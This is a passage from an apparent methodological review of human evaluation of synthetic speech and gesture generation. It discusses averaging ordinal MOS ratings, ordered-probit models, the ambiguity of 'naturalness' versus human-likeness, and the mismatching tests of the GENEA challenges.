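All of these results are averages. The labels put the responses in order, with "excellent" better than "good" and "good" better than "fair", so the ratings are ordinal data. Averaging them assumes that the steps between labels are equal, which would make them interval data. The listeners have not been told that the steps are equal, and this is hard to check. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) cites a survey of research on text generation in which 31 of 38 papers treated such ratings as interval data and only one justified it.

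Suppose the ratings of the speech team's systems A and B, which average 4.1 and 3.9, had the distributions below. The last column gives the averages if "excellent" is only 0.4 of a step above "good" and so counts as 4.4 instead of 5.

| System | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent | Average, equal steps | Average, "excellent" = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 4.10 | 3.83 |
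| B | 0% | 15% | 80% | 5% | 3.90 | 3.87 |

The listeners' answers are the same in both columns, but the ranking of the two systems is reversed. Listeners consistently rated B good, and rated A often excellent but sometimes poor. Whether A's excellent clips make up for its poor ones depends on how much better an excellent clip is than a good one.

If g is the distance from "good" to "excellent" and the other steps are 1, A's lead is

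lead = 0.40 × g − 0.20

A has 40 percentage points more "excellent" ratings, each worth g more than a "good". It also has 10 points more "poor" ratings, each two steps below a "good". The systems tie when g is 0.5, so the lead of 0.2 that A has with equal steps disappears only if the top step is half as large as the others or smaller. A smaller lead would disappear with a smaller reduction in the top step. If 5% of A's ratings moved from "good" to "poor", its average would be 4.0, and the systems would tie at a top step of 0.75.

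Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend checking for stochastic dominance before comparing averages. One system dominates another if, for every point on the scale, the share of its ratings at or above that point is at least as large as the other's. The dominant system's average cannot be lower, however unequal the steps between scale points. Neither A nor B dominates, because 85% of B's ratings are "good" or better, compared with 75% of A's, but A has far more "excellent" ratings.

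### The ordered-category model

Researchers can also estimate the distances between categories from the data. In an ordered-category model, often called an ordered probit model, each listener's impression falls somewhere on a hidden continuous scale. Thresholds divide that scale into response categories, and the listener picks the category that contains the impression. Five categories need four thresholds, which may be unevenly spaced.

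If the impressions of a system follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of category i is

P(category i) = Φ((τ_i − μ) / σ) − Φ((τ_(i−1) − μ) / σ)

Here τ_i is the threshold at the top of category i, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The lowest category has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. The hidden scale has no natural units, so the analyst chooses them, for example by giving one system a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

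With system A as that reference, the threshold between "poor" and "fair" is at −1.28, because 10% of the system's ratings are "poor" and 10% of a standard normal distribution lies below −1.28. Another 15% are "fair", which puts the threshold between "fair" and "good" at −0.67. The same calculation puts the threshold between "good" and "excellent" at 0.13. The category "good" is therefore 0.80 wide and "fair" 0.61.

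The same thresholds must also produce B's ratings, of which 15% lie below −0.67 and 95% below 0.13. This happens if B's impressions have a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A is therefore better under the model, as it is by the ordinary averages, but the model also shows that impressions of A vary about three times as much as impressions of B.

The model and the averages can also rank voices differently, especially near the top of the scale. Suppose impressions of one voice centre on 4.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and those of another centre on 4.8 with a standard deviation of 1.2. Listeners round to the nearest whole point and cannot go above 5. The first voice then averages 4.63 and the second 4.43, reversing the second voice's true lead of 0.2, because the scale caps the second voice's many very high impressions at 5 but still records its low ones.

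*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) makes the general case for ordered-category models. In one of its examples, metric and ordered-category models rank two films in opposite orders, and the ordered-category model fits the ratings much better (Kruschke's blog post on the article, 2018).

A model can fit the ratings better and still get the hidden order wrong. In the example of the two voices, the model would have to estimate how far impressions went beyond "excellent" from the shape of the distribution below it, and that estimate may be wrong if impressions are not normally distributed. Listeners may also have no impression beyond "excellent", in which case the lower average is the fairer summary.

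Treating text ratings as interval data may lead to more missed differences than reversed ones. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) fitted ordered-category models to existing ratings of generated text and used the results to simulate new experiments. They analysed each experiment with both an ordered-category model and a linear model, which treats the ratings as interval data. Both models allowed for lenient raters and difficult texts. The ordered-category model detected real differences more often in every setting, and with 50 texts it did about as well as the linear model with 100.

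This saving is probably a best case, because Howcroft and Rieser generated the data from the same kind of model that performed best. Real raters' impressions may not be normally distributed, and raters may not all share the same thresholds.

### Averages and preferences

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take the objection further and question whether averages can show which system people prefer. They borrow the idea of utility from economics, using it to mean how good a rater finds a text. A system produces many texts, so choosing between systems is like choosing between lotteries. Ranking systems by average rating is correct only if raters would choose the lottery with the higher average utility and the ratings measure utility properly. They argue that both conditions often fail.

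Unequal steps are one reason, but rounding can reverse a preference even when the steps are equal. In their model, the rater's utility runs from 0 to 5 and the rating is that utility rounded up to a whole number. Suppose every text from system X has a utility of 3.9, while half of system Y's texts have a utility of 3.1 and the other half 4.1. X has the higher average utility, 3.9 against 3.6, but all its texts are rated 4. Y's texts are rated 4 or 5 in equal numbers, so its average rating is 4.5. Rounding added 0.1 to X's average and 0.9 to Y's. A reversal occurs whenever the extra amount added to the worse system exceeds the true difference between the systems.

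The proof is sound, but the example requires utilities just above or just below the boundaries. When impressions spread over several categories, rounding distorts averages much less, and a reversal is likely only if the systems are almost equal.

Raters also use the scale differently. If three raters each prefer Y by half a point and a fourth prefers X by two points, X has the higher average. The fourth rater may feel more strongly or may just use a wider range of the scale, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which. Shared examples of the best and worst possible output would help to align the raters, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think this works only for tasks where people can agree on what a perfect answer looks like, such as translation but not story writing.

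Averages also hide rare disasters. A chatbot that occasionally produces offensive text may be unusable even if its average rating is high.

To test the argument, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had 90 crowdworkers read stories by a human writer and by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The workers rated stories from 1 to 5. After reading five stories from each system, they also judged the systems directly by giving the percentage chance that one was a better writer than another. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected each model to beat the next smaller one, the human to beat the smallest model, and the human and the largest model to tie. The direct judgements matched all five expectations and the ratings matched two.

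This result is weaker evidence against averaging than it seems. The average ratings did put the four models in the expected order, with gaps of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.24, but the two smaller gaps were not statistically significant. The only difference in order was that the largest model scored 0.39 above the human instead of tying, and the expectation of a tie came from an earlier study with other readers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say their tests had almost perfect power to detect the gaps they observed, which is hard to reconcile with two of those gaps being non-significant. Also, only one of the two methods asked people to compare whole systems, so averaging was not the only difference between them.

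The percentage method estimates how likely people are to prefer a system, but not how much they prefer it, so a tiny improvement that everyone notices could score as highly as a large one.

### Why averages usually survive

The best defence of averages is that listeners seem to treat the steps as roughly equal. Dall and colleagues cite a comparison from the 2008 Blizzard Challenge, between five-point ratings and positions on an unnumbered slider, that supported this view. The straight-line conversion between five- and seven-point ratings of shops and restaurants also supports it. Neither result proves that equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in perceived quality, because people may space their answers evenly out of habit. But the steps do not need to be exactly equal. In the example above, A kept its lead over B until the top step was half the size of the others.

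Weijters and colleagues, drawing on earlier simulations, say that linear methods approximate the data quite well once a scale has five or more points. Psychologists rarely use other methods. According to *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching notes, Liddell and Kruschke looked at 68 psychology articles that analysed ordinal data, and all of them treated the data as interval.

Alternatives to the mean also have drawbacks. The median requires no assumption about the distances between labels, but it discards most of the information in the ratings. For example, A and B both have a median of "good", although listeners called A "excellent" nine times as often as B.

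Cooper and colleagues recommend rank tests, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for MOS data because the ratings are ordinal. Some rank tests, including the Mann-Whitney test, in effect measure how often a rating of one system is higher than a rating of the other. In a random pair of ratings, one for each system, A's is higher 47% of the time and B's 24%; otherwise they tie. The test would favour A whatever the size of the top step, but only by leaving out how bad A's poor clips are. Schnuerch and colleagues therefore argue that rank tests do not solve the problem when neither distribution dominates.

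Ordered-category models keep more of the information in the ratings, and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) offer a tutorial with free software. But the analyst has to justify the assumptions about thresholds and normal distributions, and report differences on a hidden scale that few readers can interpret.

The choice of method is most likely to change which system ranks higher when the averages are close and one system's ratings are much more spread out, particularly near the top of the scale. A team can check for this by publishing the number of ratings in each category. If one system dominates, its average is higher however the labels are spaced, and the Mann-Whitney test will also favour it. An ordered-category model could still favour the other system, as it could favour the second of the two voices above even though the first voice's ratings dominate.

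Claims about the size of a difference need more caution than claims about order. In the team's test, A leads B by 0.2 and the human recordings lead A by 0.4, so A's lead over B looks half as large as its gap to the recordings. The recordings' ratings might be 60% "excellent", 30% "good" and 10% "fair". If the step from "good" to "excellent" were twice as large as each of the other steps, A would then lead B by 0.60 and the recordings would lead A by 0.55. The order would be the same, but A's lead over B would be larger than its gap to the recordings.

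## Naturalness and human-likeness

Speech researchers ask listeners to rate naturalness more often than any other quality, but they usually leave listeners to decide what the word means. It could mean at least four things: that a voice sounds like a person, has no audible faults, matches a particular recording, or sounds the way the listener expects in the situation.

These meanings can conflict. Someone who mumbles into a bad telephone is human, but their speech has faults. An actor can read a line differently from the reference recording and still sound just as human. A newsreader's perfect delivery would be odd in a bedtime story. If one listener gives the mumbler a lower rating than another does, they may have heard the same things and disagree only about what "natural" means.

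### What listeners say they mean

Shirali-Shahreza (2023), in *How Should We Define Voice Naturalness*, ran a test like those used for text-to-speech systems and examined the definitions of naturalness that participants had used. The definitions differed and sometimes contradicted each other, though closeness to a real human voice was a major theme. Shirali-Shahreza recommends defining naturalness for listeners and asking separately about qualities such as clarity and accent.

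Shirali-Shahreza and Penn (2023), in *Better Replacement for TTS Naturalness Evaluation*, also asked listeners to define naturalness at the end of a listening test. They sorted the answers into categories, counted them, and used the results to propose questions that could replace the one about naturalness. Because people may partly invent explanations for ratings they have already given, the answers are good evidence that "naturalness" has no shared meaning, but weaker evidence of what affected the scores.

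The two researchers had already criticized the naturalness MOS in *MOS Naturalness and the Quest for Human-Like Speech* (2018), where they argued for pairwise comparisons instead. They used these to compare four text-to-speech systems with North American and Indian speakers, and concluded that synthetic speech had been human-like for some time. In 2026 they divided naturalness into eight dimensions, according to *Natural ≠ Preferred*, a blog post by Podonos, a company that ranks synthetic voices.

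Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Naturalness*, drew on linguistics to divide naturalness into ten dimensions, including correct sounds, intonation, speaking rate and emotional tone. Three linguists listened to synthetic clips and marked each dimension as either perfect or faulty, so the scheme treats naturalness as freedom from faults. Their agreement, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.82 for stress on the right syllable but only 0.47 for intonation and 0.46 for expressiveness. Some of the dimensions are therefore almost as open to interpretation as naturalness itself. Agreement on ordinary synthetic speech is probably lower, because Bamgbose and colleagues deliberately planted faults and gave priority to clips on which the linguists agreed.

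One of the ten dimensions is "human plausibility", which means that a human body could produce the sound. Most listeners probably expect more from a human-like voice. A voice that stresses the wrong syllable in every word would be plausible in this sense, but few people would take it for a native speaker.

### Human-likeness and expectation

In *What is Naturalness?*, Pandey, Le Maguer and Harte (2025) considered what different people who work with synthetic voices want from them, and grouped the meanings of naturalness under human-likeness and appropriateness. They consider human-likeness an important goal but not a full account of naturalness. Without a definition, they say, researchers either keep running uninformative tests or argue for dropping the term.

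The voice researchers Nussbaum, Frühholz and Schweinberger also proposed two meanings of naturalness in 2025: human-likeness, and deviation from a reference that counts as fully natural. The reference may be a recording or an idea in the rater's head. If it is the rater's idea of a typical human voice, the two meanings are hard to distinguish. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* describes the proposal this way, as distance from a prototypical human voice. By that measure, someone with an unusual voice sounds less natural than someone with an ordinary one, although both are human.

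Listeners who can compare synthetic speech with a human recording may rate the speech lower because it doesn't match, even if it is a good reading. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) calls this reference-matching bias.

Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, grouped appropriateness and deviation from a reference as "context conformity", meaning how well speech meets the expectations of its context. They tested whether listeners rate the same speech differently when the instructions specify human-likeness or a particular context.

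### An experiment with real accents

UTMOS, a program that predicts mean opinion scores, tended to give real Japanese speakers of English lower scores when their English was less proficient. Onda and colleagues ran the experiment to find out whether people do the same.

The 480 clips came from recordings of five English sentences, each spoken by 20 Japanese learners and four Americans. The recordings were cleaned up because the Japanese ones were noisier. Each cleaned recording was used as it was and in three more versions made with BigVGAN, EnCodec and WORLD, which are programs that encode speech and rebuild it. The words, accent and rhythm in every clip came from a person, and the four versions of each recording differed only in their processing.

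Half of the 320 listeners were native English speakers and half were native Japanese speakers. Each rated 48 clips on the usual MOS scale under one of four instructions, for a total of 15,360 ratings. The table shows the average ratings for the clips that were cleaned but not rebuilt.

| Rate how … it sounds | English listeners: American / Japanese accent | Gap | Japanese listeners: American / Japanese accent | Gap |
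|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural | 4.28 / 2.75 | 1.53 | 4.23 / 3.33 | 0.90 |
| human-like | 3.95 / 2.89 | 1.06 | 4.00 / 3.65 | 0.35 |
| natural as native speech | 3.96 / 2.51 | 1.45 | 4.18 / 2.78 | 1.40 |
| natural as non-native speech | 3.96 / 2.91 | 1.05 | 3.54 / 3.10 | 0.44 |

Japanese and English listeners both rated the American speakers higher under every instruction, even when judging naturalness as non-native speech. Japanese listeners rated the accented speech higher than English listeners did. Onda and colleagues suggest that Japanese listeners are more used to the accent. General leniency doesn't explain the difference, because the two groups rated the American speech about equally for naturalness and for human-likeness.

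People produced all of these clips, so listeners who judged only how much a clip sounded like a person should have rated the two accents about equally for human-likeness. Japanese listeners came fairly close, but English listeners still rated the accented speech more than a point lower.

Asking English listeners about human-likeness reduced the gap between their ratings of American and accented speech by 0.47, but 0.33 of this came from lower ratings for the Americans. Their rating of the accented speech rose by only 0.14, about the size of its margin of error. Their ratings of the three rebuilt versions of the accented speech changed by +0.04, +0.03 and −0.12. Only the Japanese listeners rated all four versions of the accented speech higher when asked about human-likeness, by 0.13 to 0.32.

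The wording may have limited the effect. The full instruction was to rate "how human-like (natural as human speech) it sounds", which still included "natural", the word the experimenters were trying to clarify. Asking "How much does this sound like a real person speaking?" might have reduced the gap further.

Onda and colleagues also checked how closely the ratings given to the Japanese speakers followed their English proficiency, a stand-in for accent strength. The next table gives these correlations, averaged over the four versions of the clips. It also shows how well each instruction separated the processing methods on accented speech, measured as the difference in average rating between the clips that were only cleaned and the WORLD clips, which were usually rated lowest.

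| Instruction | Correlation with proficiency: English / Japanese listeners | Difference between methods: English / Japanese listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Human-like | 0.43 / 0.32 | 0.57 / 0.59 |
| Natural as native speech | 0.41 / 0.46 | 0.29 / 0.08 |
| Natural as non-native speech | 0.36 / 0.27 | 0.41 / 0.13 |

The correlations suggest that accent mattered less when listeners judged human-likeness, but they come from only 20 speakers, so differences of about 0.1 could easily be chance. When English listeners rated clips that were only cleaned, the correlation instead rose from 0.46 for naturalness to 0.59 for human-likeness. The average fell mainly because of the WORLD clips, where the correlation dropped from 0.52 to 0.20. Perhaps WORLD's distortions sounded so unlike a person that they mattered more than the accent.

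The evidence on separating the methods is stronger. The methods ranked in mostly the same order throughout, with the cleaned recordings and BigVGAN ahead of EnCodec and WORLD, but the differences on accented speech were clearest when listeners rated human-likeness. The differences almost vanished when Japanese listeners rated naturalness as native speech. Instructions that mention native or non-native speech may draw listeners' attention from sound quality to accent. This would also explain why the non-native instruction was not the best at separating the methods, even though its ratings had the weakest correlations with proficiency. Listeners could notice a strong accent and still consider it natural for a non-native speaker.

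With American speech, asking about human-likeness did not consistently separate the cleaned recordings from WORLD better than asking about naturalness. Among English listeners, the difference was 0.66 for human-likeness and 0.59 for naturalness. Among Japanese listeners, it was 0.61 for human-likeness and 0.74 for naturalness. Asking about human-likeness therefore seems most useful when listeners might mistake an intended feature, such as an unfamiliar accent, for a fault.

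Listeners would have more trouble telling an accent from a fault in speech from real text-to-speech systems, because one system may produce a stronger accent than another and each may add its own intonation errors. Onda and colleagues recommend asking about human-likeness and choosing raters who know the accent.

UTMOS and two similar programs agreed best with the human-likeness ratings. When English listeners rated accented speech, UTMOS's scores correlated at 0.42 with human-likeness and 0.26 with naturalness. This may mean that such programs, which are trained on ordinary listening tests, mostly predict human-likeness. The human-likeness ratings may also have been less noisy, which would raise their correlation.

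### What counts as human-like motion

Human-likeness is one of the two qualities that raters judge most often in gesture research. Nagy and colleagues describe it as how much a movement looks like something a person might produce, regardless of whether the speaker actually made that movement or whether it suits the words. Scratching an ear during a lecture can therefore be perfectly human-like, even though it is unrelated to what the speaker is saying.

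The GENEA Challenges remove sound and subtitles from these tests so that viewers judge only the movement. If viewers could hear the speech, they might rate an awkward gesture highly because it coincides with the right word. The organisers based this decision partly on research into synthetic faces, where playing speech had distorted the ratings. A drawback of muting is that some movements make sense only with the words. For example, a hand that shoots up on "Stop!" may look like a twitch without the sound.

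Nagy and colleagues report that papers and instructions to raters may use "quality", "naturalness", "realism" and "lifelikeness" interchangeably. One study asked raters which motion was most believable, and another asked whether the motion resembled a real human. These questions differ, since a cartoon bear can move believably without resembling a human. A third study had raters judge the "realism and naturalness" of both expression and gestures, so a low score could have several causes.

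"Smooth" is also a poor substitute for "human-like". A figure that drifts slowly from one pose to the next moves smoothly but doesn't look alive, and people make abrupt movements, such as slapping a table. Some researchers test smoothness separately to catch jerky, still or lethargic motion, which is common in badly trained systems.

Diversity is a property of a set of clips, so researchers have to show raters several clips from the same system together to measure it. If a system produces the same shrug for every sentence, each clip may look smooth and realistic, and a viewer who sees only one or two cannot know that the system makes no other gesture.

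These words were probably easier to confuse when most systems were poor, because a figure that jerks or freezes scores badly on nearly all of them. As systems improve, a single rating is weaker evidence that motion is smooth, realistic and diverse.

### Gestures in virtual reality

People usually rate gestures on flat screens, although many virtual characters are now meant for virtual reality. *Gesture Evaluation in Virtual Reality* (Werner, Beskow and Deichler, 2024) compares ratings from 30 people who viewed motion both on a screen and through a headset. The motion came from recordings of people and from three systems that ranked at the top for human-likeness in the 2023 GENEA Challenge.

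In one part of the test, participants watched a single figure without sound and rated how natural its movement was. In the other two parts, they heard a conversation and rated how well the gestures fitted the speech or the other person's behaviour. Each participant rated 12 clips in each part and each setting, which produced a total of 2,160 ratings.

The overall average rating was 3.11 on the screen and 3.24 in virtual reality, a small but statistically significant difference. Naturalness contributed little to it, averaging 2.86 on the screen and 2.91 in virtual reality, which was not a significant difference. The two ratings of fit rose more, by 0.15 and 0.20, but neither increase was significant by itself. The overall result therefore does not show that gestures look more natural in virtual reality.

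The setting may matter more for telling real motion from generated motion. On the screen, recorded human motion was not among the top-rated sources for naturalness, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the middle-ranked system. In virtual reality, it ranked at or near the top, and all the sources differed significantly. Participants also agreed more closely about naturalness in virtual reality, with a coefficient of 0.57 compared with 0.40 on the screen (1 would mean that everyone ranked the sources identically).

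However, each source supplied only three clips for each part of the test, so one awkward clip could have changed that source's position. Most participants were young Northern Europeans with little experience of virtual reality, and 83% preferred it to the screen. Most also said that virtual reality improved naturalness and human-likeness, although their ratings of naturalness barely changed. The novelty of the headset may have affected their opinion of the experience more than their judgement of the motion.

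Across the whole experiment, the three systems ranked in much the same order as in the GENEA Challenge, which asked about human-likeness. The choice between "naturalness" and "human-likeness" may therefore matter less for silent motion than for accented speech, though nobody in this experiment rated the same clips with both words.

### Which question to ask

When a generated voice or figure is meant to pass for a person, it is better to ask raters how human-like it is than how natural it is. Many listeners already take "natural" to mean "human-like", and researchers can check the ratings by including real people. If a real speaker scores 2.9 for human-likeness, something is wrong with the test or the raters, whereas a 2.9 for naturalness may just reflect an unfamiliar accent.

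Defining naturalness as human-likeness in the instructions may have much the same effect, provided the response labels match. In *Exploring Prosodic Features Modelling for Secondary Emotions Needed for Empathetic Speech Synthesis*, 29 people rated emotional voices intended for healthcare robots. The instructions defined naturalness as closeness to the human voice, but the labels ran from "very unnatural" to "very natural", so some raters may have chosen a label using their own sense of the word.

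Researchers also need to decide which humans the voice should resemble. A synthetic voice with a familiar accent might score higher than a real speaker with an unfamiliar one because of the accent alone, so whether synthetic speech counts as human-like depends partly on which speakers it is compared with. The Max Planck Society's *Human or machine?* describes a study in which the meaning and structure of the speech, and the listener's age and knowledge of the language, affected how human a voice sounded. This is another reason to give every system the same sentences and similar listeners.

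Human-likeness scores are also a poor measure of how good a performance is. A system that perfectly copied a bored reader who stumbles over every other line would deserve full marks for human-likeness. A company that wants an audiobook narrator needs to ask raters at least one more question, about faults or about how well the voice suits the book.

Human-likeness is most clearly inadequate as a measure for characters that aren't meant to seem human. *Giving Robots a Voice* (2024) presents a speech system whose voices range from heavily distorted to lifelike, because the best voice for a robot may be quite unlike a person's. *Sound design for HRI* describes the search for a voice for an animal-like robot that would balance human and robotic qualities, so that users would be less inclined to treat the robot as a person. In that study, 99 people rated three voices separately for appropriateness,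 sociability and naturalness. Ranking the voices by human-likeness alone would have put the most human one first, even if it defeated the purpose of the design.

There is some evidence that people prefer human-like voices even for robots. In *Robot Voices in Daily Life*, participants rated five voices and tended to find the more human-like ones more pleasant (a correlation of 0.70) and less eerie (−0.57). They rated the real human voice least eerie. But the same people supplied all the ratings, so a general liking for a voice could have raised its scores for both human-likeness and pleasantness.

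*The Human Takes It All* also found that more human-like speakers seemed less eerie. Ratings of pleasantness and trustworthiness predicted how much people liked a synthetic voice, but ratings of human-likeness and naturalness did not. The study compared only three voices, so it is weak evidence that human-likeness doesn't affect liking. Still, a team that wants to know whether people will like a robot's voice should ask them directly. For a dragon in a game or a toy dog, the voice rated most human-like could even be the wrong one, so raters should judge how well the voice suits the character.

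## Appropriateness and its confusion with quality

Appropriateness is how well output fits its context. For gestures, the context is usually the speech they accompany. A hand that drops on a stressed word fits the rhythm, and a hand that traces a spiral as the speaker describes a staircase fits the meaning. In a conversation, gestures can also fit the other person's behaviour, such as a nod when that person makes a point. For a synthetic voice, the context is its use, such as reading a novel aloud or announcing a delayed train.

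A clip can be of high quality and still be inappropriate, so raters judging appropriateness have to disregard quality. The best evidence of how badly this can fail comes from gesture research, where the organisers of the GENEA Challenges asked raters to do it, found a problem and changed their method.

### Direct ratings in 2020

In the GENEA Challenge 2020, five teams trained systems on the same recordings of one actor. *A Large, Crowdsourced Evaluation of Gesture Generation Systems on Common Data* (Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues, 2021) compared these systems with two older ones and with the actor's own movements. Each page showed up to eight versions of a clip about ten seconds long, and raters scored each version from 0 to 100. In one study, 125 people watched silent clips and rated human-likeness. In the other, 125 people also heard the speech and answered "How appropriate are the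 gestures for the speech?" They were told to disregard the quality of the motion.

Raters gave the actor's motion a median appropriateness of 81. When the organisers shuffled his clips so that each one accompanied the wrong speech, the median fell to 56. The best synthetic system reached only 50, even though it had generated its motion for the speech that raters heard.

The actor's movements were the same in both conditions, so the 25-point difference must come from how well they fit the speech, which means raters did notice when the two belonged together. But the lifelike motion of the shuffled clips most likely explains why they scored higher than the synthetic systems. Part of the shuffled clips' score may still have been deserved, since many gestures are simple beats of the hand that can happen to suit unrelated speech. Kucherenko and colleagues add that a mismatch may be easier to see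 in recordings with more pauses, where a figure might gesture during a silence.

*Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (Nagy, Voss and colleagues, 2025) cites a later re-analysis of the same data, which found a correlation of more than 0.5 between a clip's average appropriateness and its average human-likeness. Together with the high score for shuffled clips, this correlation is good evidence that the instruction to disregard quality did not work. The correlation alone would not prove that raters confused the two, because a team that builds a better system may improve both.

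Some systems ranked differently on the two scores. One of the older systems, which used only the text of the speech, had a median human-likeness of 55 and a median appropriateness of 38, while one team's entry scored 49 and 47. Kucherenko and colleagues concluded that they had partly separated the two qualities, and recommended that future challenges compare every system's motion with mismatched motion from the same system.

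How well gestures fit the speech can also distort ratings of their quality. *Reality Check* (2026) found that participants rated real human motion as less human-like when it accompanied the wrong speech, despite instructions to ignore the speech. The experimenters then ran another test without sound, as the GENEA organisers do for human-likeness. Muting does not work for appropriateness ratings, because raters need to hear the speech to judge whether the gestures fit.

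### How mismatching works

From 2022, the GENEA organisers tested appropriateness by mismatching, which compares a system only with itself. Suppose a system has generated gestures for a sentence about fishing and another about taxes. The researchers make two videos of the fishing sentence, one with the gestures generated for it and one with the tax gestures, cut to the same length. The rater doesn't know where the gestures came from and says which video matches the speech better, or that they match it equally well.

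The same system made both sets of gestures, so a system with beautiful motion has no general advantage over one with clumsy motion. The score is the share of responses that favour the matched video, with each tie counting as half a response in its favour:

score = (matched preferred + ½ × ties) / all responses

If a system ignores the speech, the gestures it generates for the tax sentence will suit the fishing sentence as well as the gestures it generates for the fishing sentence do. Raters then either call the videos equal or guess, and the guesses split about evenly. A score of 50% therefore means that raters detected no fit between the gestures and the particular speech.

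Ten teams took part in *The GENEA Challenge 2022* (2022). Recorded human motion scored 74% for appropriateness, and every synthetic system scored lower. For human-likeness, however, at least one synthetic system scored above the human recordings.

Raters in 2022 could only pick one video or call a tie, and the margins of error were wide. *The GENEA Challenge 2023* (Kucherenko, Woo and colleagues, 2023) therefore let raters say whether a video was clearly or only slightly better. Twelve teams entered, and the organisers added two baseline systems. In all, 600 people judged how well the gestures fitted the speech, and another 200 rated human-likeness without sound. The table shows the human recordings and four of the entries, which the organisers identified only by letters.

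| Source | Human-likeness (median) | Matched better | Equal | Mismatched better | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 71 | 1,207 | 185 | 374 | 73.6% |
| SG | 69 | 1,017 | 201 | 589 | 61.8% |
| SJ | 51 | 859 | 391 | 556 | 58.4% |
| SF | 65 | 880 | 261 | 670 | 55.8% |
| SC | 9 | 356 | 1,057 | 390 | 49.1% |

The human recordings scored 73.6% (1,207 plus half of 185, divided by 1,766 responses). Twelve of the 14 synthetic systems scored significantly above chance, but most only slightly. SF came close to the human recordings in human-likeness but scored less than six points above chance for how well it fitted the speech. SJ looked much less human but fitted the speech a little better.

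Guessing would give a score of 50%, so SG's 61.8% is only half as far above chance as the 73.6% for human recordings. If raters recognised the right pairing in some comparisons and guessed in the rest, they recognised it in 47% of comparisons for the human recordings and 24% for SG. Even real gestures are often hard to match to their own speech in a clip of about nine seconds.

### Fit to a conversation partner

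The 2023 organisers also used mismatching to test whether a figure responded to the person it was listening to. They chose 29 clips in which the partner was talking and the recorded listener visibly reacted, for example by nodding. Each system generated the listener's motion twice, once from the real partner's speech and movements and once from those of a partner in another conversation. The 423 raters saw both versions beside the real partner and chose the one that suited the interaction better.

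The human recordings scored 67.9%, and the best synthetic system scored 53.5%. The human score is not a fair target because the mismatched human motion was easier to spot. Nobody had recorded the same person saying the same things while listening to a different partner, so the mismatched motion came from a moment when the listener's own speech was also different.

Three synthetic systems did significantly better than chance, and two did significantly worse, at 46.7% and 44.0%. A score below 50% suggests that a system responds to the partner, but in a way that raters find less suitable than its response to someone else. One of these two, SG, had the gestures that best fitted its own speech. Kucherenko and colleagues could not explain this, but suggest that the artificial combinations of speech and partner may have affected some systems.

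One baseline had no access to the partner, so it received the same input for both versions and neither could be a better response. Raters still expressed a preference in 536 of 1,006 comparisons, choosing the "matched" version 267 times and the "mismatched" version 269 times. This split is evidence that 50% is the right reference point and that a preference in one comparison may mean nothing.

### What published tests had missed

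Few researchers outside the challenges adopted the method. Nagy and colleagues surveyed 26 papers on gesture generation from leading computer-vision and graphics conferences between 2023 and 2025. In 21 of them, the researchers tested some kind of fit, such as rhythm, meaning or emotional style. None used mismatching or otherwise controlled for motion quality. They generally showed raters the same kind of videos as in the quality test and changed only the question.

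A system with smooth, lifelike motion could therefore score well for fit without using the speech. Readers of many of the papers also had little chance to notice this, because only 14 of the 26 compared the system with recorded human motion, including just three of the eight from 2025. Direct comparisons between the 26 systems covered only 19 of the 325 possible pairs, and ten of those 19 involved weak baselines released with a dataset.

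Nagy and colleagues then organised a benchmark of six published models. They asked each model's original authors to generate gestures for BEAT2, a widely used collection of speech and recorded motion, and to submit five versions of every clip so that nobody could pick the best one. The tests used 108 speech segments of 7 to 12 seconds. More than 600 people cast over 16,000 votes.

To test realism, their term for human-likeness, they showed silent videos from two sources and asked in which video the character gestured "more like a real person". To test appropriateness, they modified mismatching so that both videos in a pair had the same motion and differed only in audio.

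They used identical motion in both videos so that neither could look better, because the earlier method had not completely removed the influence of quality. A system may move well in one clip and jerkily in the next, so the gestures for the tax sentence may look better than those for the fishing sentence. The same re-analysis that found the correlation in the 2020 data showed that such differences explained a significant part of raters' choices in mismatching tests. Since the better-looking clip is sometimes the matched one and sometimes the mismatched one, these differences probably add noise and move scores closer to 50%.

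Swapping the audio could cause a similar problem if raters preferred one voice or sentence. Nagy and colleagues therefore used the same speaker's voice in both videos and used each speech segment equally often as the matched and the mismatched audio.

### The benchmark's results

In the first round, human motion scored about 74% for appropriateness. The best two models, DiffuseStyleGesture and HoloGest, scored about 60%, and Semantic Gesticulator scored about 57%. The other three, AMUSE, ConvoFusion and RAG-Gesture, scored about 50%, meaning that their gestures suited the intended speech no better than a random segment of speech from the same speaker.

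The supplement to *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* extends the benchmark to 20,000 votes and adds a seventh model, Seamless. The table gives the extended results. For the original six models, these differ little from the first-round results. The realism column shows how often each model is expected to beat human motion in a silent comparison, calculated from its Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses. The published results come from the models' own papers, which used different tests.

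| Source | Published result for fit | Realism: expected wins against human motion | Appropriateness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless | – | 49% | 75.1% |
| Human motion | – | – | 73.9% |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 4.1 out of 5 (human 4.2) | 8% | 60.9% |
| HoloGest | 4.47 out of 5 (human 4.61) | 42% | 60.0% |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 0.41 for meaning (human 0.37) | 41% | 57.3% |
| AMUSE | 35% wins, 52% losses against human | 15% | 51.8% |
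| ConvoFusion | 2.97 out of 5 (human 3.53) | 45% | 49.5% |
| RAG-Gesture | preferred to human 44.6% of the time | 43% | 49.1% |

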